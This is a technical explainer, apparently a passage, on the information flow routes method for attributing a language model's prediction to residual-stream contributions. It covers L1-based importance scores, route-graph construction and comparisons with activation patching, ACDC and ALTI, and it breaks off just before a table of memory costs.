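# Information flow routes: tracing a language model's prediction by keeping only the largest contributions to the residual stream

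## What are information flow routes, and what problem do they address?

Information flow routes are a way to explain one prediction of a language model by showing which of its internal steps contributed most to it. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) proposed the method for transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. One of its test cases is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". To predict that word, the model runs 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks at every position in the sentence. Most of this computation probably has little to do with predicting "Mary", and researchers would like to know which parts matter.

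The sentence belongs to a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call indirect object identification. The first clause introduces two people, the second repeats one of them as the giver, and the model has to supply the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the giver's name 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. The 99.3% figure compares only the two names, so the right one did not have to be the model's top choice overall. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used its own set of prompts and found that the model was 79.7% accurate. The task is convenient for trying out a method of explanation because the model can usually do it and a simple rule solves it: find the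 names, drop the repeated one, and output the one that is left.

### From words to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, that encodes the token and its position in the text. It keeps one vector per position and updates it in each layer. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) describes each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers as 12 attention heads followed by a feed-forward block.

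Attention is the only mechanism that moves information from one position to another. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well the vectors at the two positions match, by a measure the head learned in training. The head then transforms the vector at each of those positions with its own matrix, multiplies it by the weight, and adds up the results. It can't use later positions, because they hold the text that the model has to predict. In the Mary sentence, Wang and colleagues found a few heads in the last layers that, at the final "to", put an average of 0.59 of their weight on the correct name and copy it to that position.

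A feed-forward block handles each position separately. It passes the position's vector through a wider layer with a non-linear step, so it can compute functions that a weighted sum of its inputs can't.

Neither kind of block overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to the vector it started from, and the sequence of vectors that results at one position is the residual stream. Ferrando and Voita credit this view of the transformer to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Leaving constant terms aside, one layer does the following at each position:

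- vector after attention = vector before + output of head 1 + … + output of head 12
- vector after the layer = vector after attention + output of the feed-forward block

Layer normalisation makes it harder to separate the contributions to the stream. Before each block reads the stream, it takes a copy of the vector, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division isn't linear, because the standard deviation depends on the vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to treat the standard deviation as a constant once the model has processed the prompt. Normalisation then becomes a linear operation plus a fixed shift, so it can be applied to each contribution separately and the results added together with the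 shift.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, normalises it once more, and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for each vocabulary entry. This gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. "Mary" is the model's top prediction if its score is the highest.

Since every step is an addition, one can list everything the model added at the last position and see which items favour "Mary". This is useful, but it doesn't show where those additions came from. A head that copies a name from position 2 reads a vector that other heads and feed-forward blocks had already changed, and those in turn read still earlier vectors. Tracing the prediction further back requires a map of all the connections.

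### The full graph

Ferrando and Voita draw that map as a graph. A node is the vector at one token position after one block, so each layer has two nodes per position, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block. An edge is one of three kinds of connection through which a node adds a vector to a later node.

Attention edges run to the post-attention node from the previous layer's output at the same position and at every earlier one. Each attention edge splits into sub-edges, one per head, because each of the 12 heads can carry different information from "Mary" to the final "to". Every node also has an incoming residual edge, which carries the old vector forward unchanged. A feed-forward edge runs alongside the residual edge from the post-attention node to the node above it and carries the feed-forward block's output.

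The Mary prompt has 13 words and a comma, which come to 15 tokens with the start-of-text marker that many tools add. Each position can attend to itself and every earlier position, which makes 120 pairs. Each of the 12 layers has one attention edge per pair, for a total of 1,440 edges, and each edge has 12 sub-edges, one per head, for a total of 17,280. The graph also has 360 residual edges and 180 feed-forward edges. Last-layer connections into earlier positions cannot affect the answer, because no later layer can carry their output to the final "to". Excluding them leaves 16,020 attention sub-edges that could have contributed to the prediction of "Mary".

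That is for one short sentence in a small and old model. Llama 2-7B, the largest model in the original experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads, and the same 15 tokens would give it 122,880 sub-edges. The number of sub-edges grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives GPT-2 Small about 72 million. Nobody can read a graph that large, so an explanation has to leave out nearly all of it, and the difficulty is choosing what to keep.

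### Circuits, and the trouble with finding them by intervention

Before information flow routes, researchers chose the relevant parts of a model by looking for a circuit, which Wang and colleagues define as a subgraph of the model responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit for the indirect-object task has 26 attention heads and covers 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

One can test whether a component belongs in a circuit by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input. The choice of replacement can affect the results. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's typical output as a kind of constant. They instead used averages over sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Claire gave a drink to".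 An average over ordinary two-name sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is half of the solution to the task.

Ablation can also test a finished circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare its behaviour with that of the intact model. The closer the match, the higher the circuit's faithfulness. The entire model is perfectly faithful by this measure, so Wang and colleagues also checked whether their circuit contained parts that the task did not need.

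The usual tool for the search is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the common version, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores its internal values, then runs it on a different prompt while overwriting some values with the stored ones, and observes the effect on the output. For example, a researcher might store one head's output from the sentence about Anna, Peter and Claire and insert it into the run on the Mary sentence. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks, that head was carrying information that differs between the two sentences.

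The results therefore depend on the second prompt. If a head does the same job on both prompts, it produces the same output on both, so swapping one output for the other changes nothing, however much the model depends on that head. Researchers also have to design a contrasting prompt that removes the behaviour under study and keeps everything else, and it is far from clear what that prompt would be for an arbitrary sentence from a news article. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared three automatic search methods and found all of them very sensitive to the choice of contrasting prompts.

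Patching also takes a lot of computation, because each patch tests only one component or connection and requires a new run of the model. ACDC, a search program by Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works back through the graph, removing an edge whenever patching it barely changes the prediction. On a task in which GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges. (Its graph ignores token positions and links components in distant layers directly, so this total is not comparable with the counts above.) Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, according to the primer by Ferrando and colleagues. This avoids most of the computation, but the method still needs a contrasting prompt.

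A subtler problem is that an intervention changes the system it is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the name to the output only when the usual heads are ablated. A researcher who ablates one of the usual heads may therefore see only a small drop and underestimate that head's role. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) showed mathematically that patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between sites. In an idealised setting with linear connections, such patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions in the class of cubic functions studied with two sites, and 71.4% with five. The paper still rightly calls patching a central experimental tool of the field, since intervening on a component is the direct way to find out what it does to the output.

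### Measuring what was added

Information flow routes come from a different line of work, which reads a model's internal values without changing them. Early work of this kind looked at attention weights and assumed that a large weight meant a large influence. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed why this assumption can fail. An attention head multiplies each weight by a transformed vector, so even a large weight has little effect if the vector is close to zero. This was widespread in BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, where separator tokens and punctuation received large weights but had short vectors, so their contributions were small. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead, which they called norm-based analysis.

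But length ignores direction, and a long vector can point away from the sum it helps form. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) therefore scored each vector by how close it is to that sum. Their method, ALTI, combines the scores across all layers into a single number for each input token. The researchers tested it on text classification and subject-verb agreement by deleting words and measuring how the model's prediction changed. By this measure, ALTI identified the words that mattered to the model better than gradient-based methods did.

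With one score per input token, a reader can see that "Mary" mattered but not how its information reached the end of the sentence. Ferrando, then an intern at Meta AI, and Voita, a researcher there, kept ALTI's scores for single connections but dropped the step that combines them across layers. They posted the paper on 27 February 2024 and published it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

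The method splits every node into its contributions, which are the vectors the model added together to form it. Each contribution gets an importance, its share of the node, based on how close it is to the sum. Starting at the final node, from which the model predicts the next token, the method keeps only the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a chosen threshold. It then repeats this at each node that a kept edge comes from, back to the input tokens. The remaining nodes and edges form the route graph for that prediction.

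The method uses only values from one ordinary run of the model on one prompt. It applies to any text because it doesn't require a contrasting sentence, and it doesn't trigger backup heads because it changes nothing in the model. The route graph also includes every large contribution, including those from heads that would do the same thing in any sentence, whereas patching identifies what distinguishes the Mary sentence from its contrast.

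The score treats the attention weights as given, so it shows what a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. It also measures a contribution's share of a sum rather than its effect, so removing a large contribution might not change the prediction. One remedy is to extract the graph with little compute and intervene afterwards. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) builds a small subgraph from the attention in a single run, then breaks the selected routes and compares the damage with that from breaking random ones. On the indirect-object task and the continuation of repeated text, breaking the selected routes did more damage in several models, although the method recovered the behaviour only in part.

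## How is the importance of one contribution measured?

Ferrando and Voita measure how close a contribution is to its node using the L1 distance, as in ALTI. This is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries. The L1 length of a vector y, written ‖y‖₁, is its L1 distance from zero, so (4, −2) has a length of 6.

If a node y is the sum of the contributions z₁, …, zₘ, then:

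- proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)
- importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) ÷ (proximity(z₁, y) + … + proximity(zₘ, y))

A contribution identical to the node has the highest possible proximity, ‖y‖₁. A contribution has a proximity of 0 if it is at least as far from the node as the zero vector is. Dividing each proximity by the sum of all the proximities gives shares that add up to 1.

### An example with small vectors

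Suppose a model adds the vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1). The node is their sum, y = (4, 2), and its L1 length is 6.

| Contribution | Distance from y | 6 − distance | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = (3, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 | 4 | 4/7 (57%) |
| z₂ = (1, 2) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3/7 (43%) |
| z₃ = (0, −1) | 4 + 3 = 7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the third vector, the node would have been (4, 3). The vector's score is negative because it points away from the sum, and the formula replaces negative scores with 0. A contribution can therefore change the node and still have an importance of 0.

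Both lengths in the formula are sums over entries, so one can work out the score for each entry separately. Here is what a contribution scores in an entry where the node has the value 4:

| Contribution's entry | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

If an entry of the contribution has the same sign as the node's entry, it adds its full size to the score until it reaches the node's value. Each unit beyond that lowers the score by one, so an entry twice the node's value adds nothing. An entry with the opposite sign lowers the score, however small it is.

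The method adds these scores over all entries (768 in GPT-2 Small) and only then replaces a negative total with 0. A contribution can therefore have the opposite sign from the node in many entries and still have a high importance. If no contribution overshoots in any entry, the totals before this last step add up to ‖y‖₁, as in the example, where 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. The shares are sevenths rather than sixths because the method replaces the −1 with 0.

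### When large contributions cancel

Overshoot matters most when large contributions nearly cancel. For example, a node with a single entry might be the sum of 10 and −9. The node is then 1, and the contributions are at distances of 9 and 10 from it. Both have a proximity of 0, even though together they make up the whole node, so the importance of each would be 0 ÷ 0. Ferrando and Voita's definition has no rule for this case, so an implementation has to add one.

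A third contribution removes the division by zero but can make the result stranger. If the model adds 10, −9.5 and 0.5, the node's value is again 1, but the 0.5 gets an importance of 100% and the 10 and the −9.5 get none.

In a real model, a total of zero is most plausible after a feed-forward block, because the node there has only two contributions, the old vector r and the block's output f. The new vector is y = r + f, so the distance from f to y is the length of r, and the block's proximity is ‖y‖₁ − ‖r‖₁, or 0 if that is negative. A feed-forward block therefore has some importance only if it makes the vector longer. A block that erases part of the stream by adding its opposite may make the vector shorter, and it then scores 0 however large its output is. If y is shorter than both r and f, both score 0 and the total is zero.

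The result also depends on how finely one divides the sum. Suppose the 10 in the first example arrives as ten separate contributions of 1. The node is still 1, but each of the ten now matches it exactly and gets a tenth of the importance. Together they get all of the importance, whereas the single contribution of 10 had a proximity of 0.

### Splitting an attention block

Ferrando and Voita cut an attention block into one vector per head and source token. For head h, at a position that attends to source position j, the vector is:

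contribution = attention weight × (normalised xⱼ) × W_V × W_O

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at the source position before the block. In GPT-2 Small, the head's value matrix W_V compresses 768 numbers into 64, and its output matrix W_O expands them back to 768. The product of the two matrices is the head's value-output matrix.

Typical code doesn't compute these vectors one by one. It takes the weighted sum inside each head, joins the 12 results into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Slicing this matrix into 12 parts, one per head, gives the same output as a sum of 12 products. Each product is itself a sum with one term per source position, and each term is a sub-edge. At the final "to" of the Mary sentence, 12 heads and 15 source positions give 180 sub-edges. With the old vector, which arrives through the residual connection, the node has 181 contributions.

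With the standard deviation held constant, as described earlier, the normalised version of one part z of a vector x is:

γ × (z − mean of z) ÷ (standard deviation of x)

where γ is the learned scale, which multiplies each entry separately. For example, the vector (5, 1) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so with γ at 1 it becomes (1, −1). Split it into (4, 2) and (1, −1), and each part becomes (0.5, −0.5) by the formula, which adds up correctly. Had one normalised each part by its own standard deviation, both would have become (1, −1), for a total of (2, −2).

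ALTI cannot split a node without this step, because Ferrando and colleagues developed it on BERT and two similar models, which normalise after adding the attention output to the old vector. Most later models normalise before each block. In GPT-2, each head reads a source vector that the model has already normalised as a whole, so the split needs no approximation. The 180 vectors add up to the heads' combined output, apart from some constants.

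The constants come from the shift in layer normalisation and from the bias terms of the attention block. They don't belong to any source token, and Ferrando and Voita leave them out of their formulas. Llama 2 has fewer of them. According to the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, Llama models have no biases in their attention matrices, and Llama 2's normalisation divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

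### From sub-edges to edges

The method compares each sub-edge with the whole node after attention, including the part that the residual connection carries over. The contributions of all the heads and of the residual connection are therefore measured as shares of the same total. Ferrando and Voita calculate the importance of an edge by adding up the importance of its sub-edges over all heads. For the edge from a position to itself, they also add the residual connection's share.

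With invented numbers for two heads and two source tokens, this looks as follows:

| Contribution to the node at "to" | From "Mary" | From "to" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Residual connection | none | 0.60 |
| Edge importance | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita also removed every sub-edge below the threshold and rescaled the remaining shares to add up to 1 before summing them over heads. At a threshold of 0.08, both entries of 0.05 would disappear from the table, the edge from "Mary" would rise to 0.33, and the edge from "to" would fall to 0.67. They saw no significant difference between the procedures with and without this step.

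The released code had a bug in this rescaling, according to a correction that the GitHub user amodaresi (2024) proposed. The code computed the attention shares correctly, but for feed-forward blocks it divided by a total that included the feed-forward shares of every position in the text, instead of only the share at the same position. As a result, a node's shares did not add up to 1.

Adding up the heads' shares can give a different result from adding up their vectors and scoring the sum. Suppose the old vector is 4, and two heads add 3 and −3 from the same source token, so the node is still 4. The old vector has a proximity of 4, the first head 3 and the second head 0. The edge from that token therefore has an importance of 3/7, although the token added nothing overall. ALTI adds up the heads' vectors for each token before it measures the distance, and would give this token 0. Ferrando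 and Voita's version shows what single heads did, but hides cases where one head cancels another's contribution.

The residual connection usually contributes much of the node's vector. Attention rollout, an earlier way of tracing tokens through a model, gave the residual connection and the attention block equal weight. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the balance in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), using the lengths of the vectors. In models trained to fill in missing words, other tokens contributed considerably less than half of the total at a position.

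### Why feed-forward blocks outscore heads

Ferrando and Voita found that feed-forward blocks generally have higher importance than attention heads. They expected this because each head supplies only a small part of an attention block's output, while the method does not divide a feed-forward block's output.

The two kinds of score are also shares of different nodes. At the final "to", a sub-edge is one of 181 contributions, so an equal share would be about 0.6%. The feed-forward block's contribution is one of only two, the other being the old vector, so an equal share would be 50%. A feed-forward importance of 0.10 and a sub-edge importance of 0.05 therefore don't show that the block contributed twice as much as the head. Ferrando and Voita suggest that one could use separate thresholds for the two, but they didn't try it.

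### Why a head attended where it did

An attention head computes its weights by matching a query, made from the vector at the current position, against a key from each source position. The method takes these weights as given, so its measure of importance leaves out any effect on them through the query or the keys.

This leaves out a central step of the Mary task. Wang and colleagues found that the heads that copy "Mary" to the end attend to her name rather than John's because earlier heads, which they call S-Inhibition heads, change the query at the final position, "to". The S-Inhibition heads do this by writing to the residual stream there, so they can still appear in the route graph, but the graph measures only their share of the residual stream vector, not their effect on attention.

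*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes UNPACK, which traces the query and the key as well as the copied value, giving each a third of the credit. It also needs only one run of the model. Chen and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts for the Mary task, starting from three of the heads that copy the name. Among the earlier heads that feed their queries, excluding the first layer, the S-Inhibition heads appeared every time, with a median rank of 1. Among those that feed their keys, they appeared 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues established by intervention, so one run does contain the information that information flow routes leave out. However, the equal split into thirds is a choice that isn't derived from the model.

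### Why the L1 distance?

Ferrando and colleagues had two objections to Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, which uses a vector's ordinary (Euclidean, or L2) length. The first was that length ignores direction. Direction matters because the vectors that form a token representation are widely spread out, especially in the early layers, while the full representations all point in roughly similar directions.

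The second objection was that a few entries of a representation are far larger than the rest, and they dominate the L2 distance because it squares each difference. For example, if a node has one entry of 10 and ten entries of 1, and one contribution supplied the 10 while another supplied all the 1s, the L1 distance gives each contribution half of the importance. Using the L2 distance in the same formula gives the first one 94%.

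Ferrando and colleagues tested both choices on three models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and four datasets, three for sentiment classification and one for subject-verb agreement. They scored the input words with each variant, then measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell when they deleted the top-scoring words and when they kept only those words. A good scoring method should produce a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second.

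To isolate the effect of distance, they first compared L2 distance with L2 length. Distance did better in all 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. On short film reviews, deleting the top-scoring words lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 0.30 when words were scored by distance and 0.134 when they were scored by length. The choice between L1 and L2 mattered less. L1 did better in 20 of the 24 comparisons, with three ties and one narrow loss, and on the same reviews it increased BERT's average drop in confidence from 0.30 to 0.317.

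This is good evidence for using distance instead of length, and weaker evidence for using L1. The evidence is indirect for information flow routes, because the tests judged scores for whole input words, combined across all layers, in models that classify text. They didn't test whether the importance assigned to a single edge in GPT-2 or Llama 2 is correct.

### Signed alternatives

A different remedy is to keep the sign. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, project each contribution onto the output of the attention block, which means measuring how far it reaches in the output's direction, and divide by the output's length. The resulting shares add up to 1 and can be negative. Cunningham and Muça Cirone apply this only to attention, but the arithmetic works for any sum of vectors, including the two examples from above:

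| Measure | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, −1) | 10 | −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (L1) | 57% | 43% | 0% | undefined | undefined |
| Share of total L2 length | 49% | 35% | 16% | 53% | 47% |
| Projection | 70% | 40% | −10% | 1,000% | −900% |

Projection shows that (0, −1) worked against the sum, but L1 importance does not. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that this kind of interference matters in practice. Many models put a lot of attention on the first token of a text, and researchers had mostly assumed this was a harmless way to use up unneeded attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the vectors from such tokens point against those from the other tokens, and concluded that these vectors actively suppress information. If such a vector also opposed the node as a whole, L1 importance would score it at 0 and it would drop out of the graph.

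They set the vectors of selected tokens to zero in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting mathematics problems and web text. For every model, dataset and number of tokens removed, projection identified the important tokens better than attention weights did, whether or not the weights were multiplied by vector length. However, they ranked tokens by the absolute size of the projection, so the experiment didn't test whether the sign is useful. It also didn't include ALTI's L1 distance, so it can't show whether projection is better than L1 distance.

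Signed shares become huge when contributions nearly cancel, as the last two columns of the table show. A method that passes such shares back through many layers would multiply one huge number by another. Chen and colleagues, whose scores are also signed, prevent this by never dividing by less than 80% of the sum of the absolute values. For 10 and −9, the smallest allowed divisor is 15.2, which makes the shares 66% and −59%. These add up to only 7%, so most of the credit is lost at that step. L1 importance avoids both problems by ignoring everything that overshoots or opposes too much, but a reader then can't see that anything cancelled.

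This loss seems to matter little for ranking input tokens. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on 300 sentences with GPT-2 Small. They blanked out the tokens of each sentence one after another, once from the most relevant to the least and once in the opposite order, and measured the gap between the two curves of the predicted word's probability. The gap was 0.084 for information flow routes and 0.085 for UNPACK. It was 0.066 for AttnLRP, an established method that passes a signed score for the predicted word back through the model, and −0.001 for a random order.

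The routes were worse at explaining why the model would choose one word over another. Chen and colleagues used prompts with three different names and measured how much one name contributed to predicting itself and how much it contributed to predicting one of the others. UNPACK gave 23.9% and 8.7%, which suggests that the model copies names. Information flow routes gave 7.2% for both, because the calculation starts from the final vector and doesn't depend on which word is being explained. The route graph is therefore the same for "Mary" and "John" at the same position.

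## How is the graph for one prediction built, and what does it cost?

Once every edge has a share, a short search from the prediction back to the input tokens produces the route graph. Ferrando and Voita give it as a few lines of pseudocode, which amount to these steps:

1. Run the model once on the text and store its internal values.
2. Choose a position and start at its last node, the vector from which the model predicts the next token.
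3. Calculate the importance of every edge that enters this node.
4. Keep each edge whose importance is above the threshold τ, together with the node it comes from.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at every newly reached node, one level at a time, down to the embeddings (the tokens' vectors before the first layer).

Only the first step requires running the model. The values at one position don't depend on later tokens, so one run over a 1,000-token text is enough to trace 1,000 predictions. Changing the threshold τ doesn't require another run.

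With τ below 0.5, the search normally gets past every feed-forward block. The two edges that enter the node above the block come from the same node below it, and their shares add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. At an attention block, the shares are spread over all earlier positions, and in a long text all of them could fall below τ, which would end the route there. This is unlikely because the residual connection usually has a large share.

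### An example with two layers and three tokens

Suppose a two-layer model is given "Thank you very". The shares below are invented, and τ is 0.04. As before, the attention edge from a position to itself includes the residual connection.

| Node examined | Edges kept | Edges dropped |
|---|---|---|
| "very" after layer 2 (start) | residual 0.70, feed-forward 0.30 | none |
| "very" after attention in layer 2 | from "Thank" 0.25, from "very" 0.72 | from "you" 0.03 |
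| "Thank" after layer 1 | residual 0.45, feed-forward 0.55 | none |
| "very" after layer 1 | residual 0.97 | feed-forward 0.03 |
| "Thank" after attention in layer 1 | from "Thank" 1.00 | none |
| "very" after attention in layer 1 | from "you" 0.15, from "very" 0.83 | from "Thank" 0.02 |

The route graph has 10 of the full graph's 24 edges. The search scored 13 edges and dropped three of them. It never scored the other 11 because they enter nodes that it didn't reach. One of those nodes is "you" after layer 1. Even if the feed-forward block there had a share of 0.90, it would not appear in the graph. The token "you" still appears because attention at "very" reads the embedding of "you" in the first layer.

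### Each decision is local

ALTI would use the same kind of shares differently. Ferrando and colleagues multiply the attention shares along each path from an input token to the final vector, then add up all the paths that start at the same token. To do this for the example, one also needs the shares for "you" in layer 1, say 0.40 from "Thank" and 0.60 from itself. The results are:

- "Thank": 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.72 × 0.02 = 0.276
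- "you": 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.72 × 0.15 = 0.126
- "very": 0.72 × 0.83 = 0.598

These add up to 1, and every path contributes, however weak. For the 15-token Mary prompt in GPT-2 Small, about 9.7 million paths lead to the final "to". ALTI doesn't have to list them, because multiplying one matrix of shares per layer gives the same totals.

The information flow routes method keeps or drops an edge based on the edge's share of the node it enters, regardless of that node's importance to the prediction. It does not multiply shares along a path, so ten successive edges with shares of 0.05 all survive a threshold of 0.04, although the product of their shares is about 10⁻¹³. An edge in the route graph therefore supplied a noticeable part of some node, but it may have had almost no influence on the final vector.

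The search can also miss a large contribution that is split across many small edges. Suppose 20 edges, each with a share of 0.03, enter a node from 20 different positions, and the vectors at all 20 positions consist mostly of information from "Mary". At τ = 0.04, the search drops all 20 edges, even though together they make up 60% of the node and ALTI would attribute most of that to "Mary".

There is still good reason to decide locally which edges to keep, because the product of the shares along a route shrinks with depth, even when the route is strong. A share of 0.5 in each layer gives a product of about 0.0002 over 12 layers and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 32. A fixed cut-off on products would therefore remove mostly early layers, and more of them in deeper models. The local rule applies the same standard at every node, which suits a graph meant to show how the model processed the text at each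 stage. Multiplied shares make more sense for ranking the input tokens.

### Starting from a vector instead of a word

The search starts from the final vector, which is the same for every candidate word, so a large contribution may be unrelated to why the model scored "Mary" higher than "John".

For example, suppose the final node is (10, 1), the sum of A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 1). Let the score of "Mary" be the first entry plus the second, and the score of "John" the first minus the second.

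| Contribution | Importance | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | Adds to the lead of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9% | 1 | −1 | 2 |

B is the only reason the model predicts "Mary", but a threshold of 0.1 would remove B from the graph. A threshold of 0.04 would keep both A and B, but A would appear ten times as important as B.

One can avoid this by starting from a word's score. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, did so with a method called ALTI-Logit. Leaving aside the final normalisation and the bias terms, a word's score splits into the same parts as the final vector:

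score of a word = (embedding + all feed-forward outputs + all attention contributions at this position) × the word's column in the output matrix

Each term raises or lowers the score by some amount. An attention contribution comes from the vector at a source position, which by then contains information from several input tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore divides the contribution among those tokens using ALTI's multiplied shares. In the paper's illustration, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the score of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

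Two words can be compared by subtracting the contributions to one word's score from the contributions to the other's. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, so "has" led by 3.1 in score. ALTI-Logit traced this lead to "report", the noun the verb must agree with.

Ferrando and colleagues tested this on sentences where a grammatical rule identifies the words that decide the answer. They scored each method by the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave those words, so a perfect score is 1. On indirect-object sentences with GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit scored 1.0, as did a simpler version that assumes every vector still represents only its own token. Deleting each word in turn to see how the prediction changed scored 0.865.

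The multiplied shares helped when the deciding word was far away. On four sets of sentences where the noun came on average 8 to 16 tokens before its verb, ALTI-Logit scored between 0.57 and 0.64, and the simpler version scored between 0.45 and 0.57. When the deciding word came immediately before the answer, as in "these children", the simpler version did better, scoring 0.74 against 0.65. This scoring assumes that the model relies on the words that grammatically determine the answer, and it may not.

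ALTI-Logit is also specific to a word only in its last step. It uses the same shares for "Mary" and "John" when it passes credit from a source position back to the input tokens, and it doesn't assign the feed-forward blocks' effects on the score to any token. It can identify which heads at the final position favoured "Mary" and which tokens they drew on, but it doesn't give a word-specific account of what happened earlier at other positions.

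### Five seconds against eight minutes

Ferrando and Voita obtained the routes for a batch of 50 indirect-object examples in 5 seconds. They quote 8 minutes for ACDC, the patching-based search described earlier, and conclude that their method is about 100 times faster.

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests, and the result of a test can depend on which edges ACDC has already removed. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order of the tests changed the outcome. Order doesn't affect the search for routes, because all the shares come from the unmodified model.

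The 8 minutes come from Conmy and colleagues' own paper, so the two times may reflect different hardware. They used an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and a coarse version of the graph that didn't separate each head's query, key and value. Larger runs, which kept more than 10% of the edges, sometimes took several hours. ACDC finds one circuit for the whole batch, whereas the routes are a separate graph for each sentence and show the token positions.

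More importantly, the hundredfold gain is over exhaustive patching, and other methods achieve it too. Attribution patching uses a gradient, which measures how much a score would change if one changed an internal value slightly:

estimated effect of a patch = (value on the contrasting prompt − value on the original prompt) × gradient of the score

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this to every edge at once. The method, edge attribution patching, needs only three passes through the model. An earlier hackathon prototype that scored heads, *arena hackathon attribution patching* (lucyfarnik, Aaquib111 and canrager), was as fast as information flow routes. Its reported time for the indirect-object task was 4.1 seconds on an A10, a less powerful GPU than the A100.

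| Method | Runs of the model | Needs a contrasting prompt? | Reported time, indirect-object task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 1 forward | no | 5 seconds |
| Attribution patching (prototype) | 2 forward, 1 backward | yes | 4.1 seconds |
| ACDC | about 1 forward per edge tested | yes | 8 minutes |

Refinements to the gradient methods can increase the compute they need. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, mentions a version that integrates gradients to make the circuits more faithful, which takes several backward passes. This is still far less compute than one run per edge would take.

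Information flow routes need neither a contrasting prompt nor a choice of score. That is a better reason to prefer them to gradient-based patching than speed, which is a weak one. Syed and colleagues couldn't use ACDC's usual score, a general measure of how far the output probabilities have moved, because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed and so its gradient there is zero. They instead used scores designed for each task, such as the lead of one name over another. A researcher who uses their method has to decide in advance which words to compare, but has the benefit of an answer about those particular words.

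Building each graph with little compute matters most for studies that need many graphs. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) used the search on 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They considered patching every edge infeasible at that scale. They took 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia and extracted a subgraph for each passage at each of 15 thresholds, for a total of 75,000 subgraphs per model. They kept the search but replaced the importance score with the L1 length of each contribution, because the original score poorly predicted which edges would reproduce the model's output. The search works with any score that assigns a number to each edge.

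### Memory for long prompts

Building the graph can still take a lot of memory, even though it needs only a single run. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive program built on the method and lists the values it uses, including the residual stream before and after each block, the output of each block and head, the attention weights, and the part of each head's output that came from each token. These per-token parts are the sub-edges, and each is a full vector.

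For GPT-2 Small, at two bytes per number, the main items would take up the following space if a program stored all of them:

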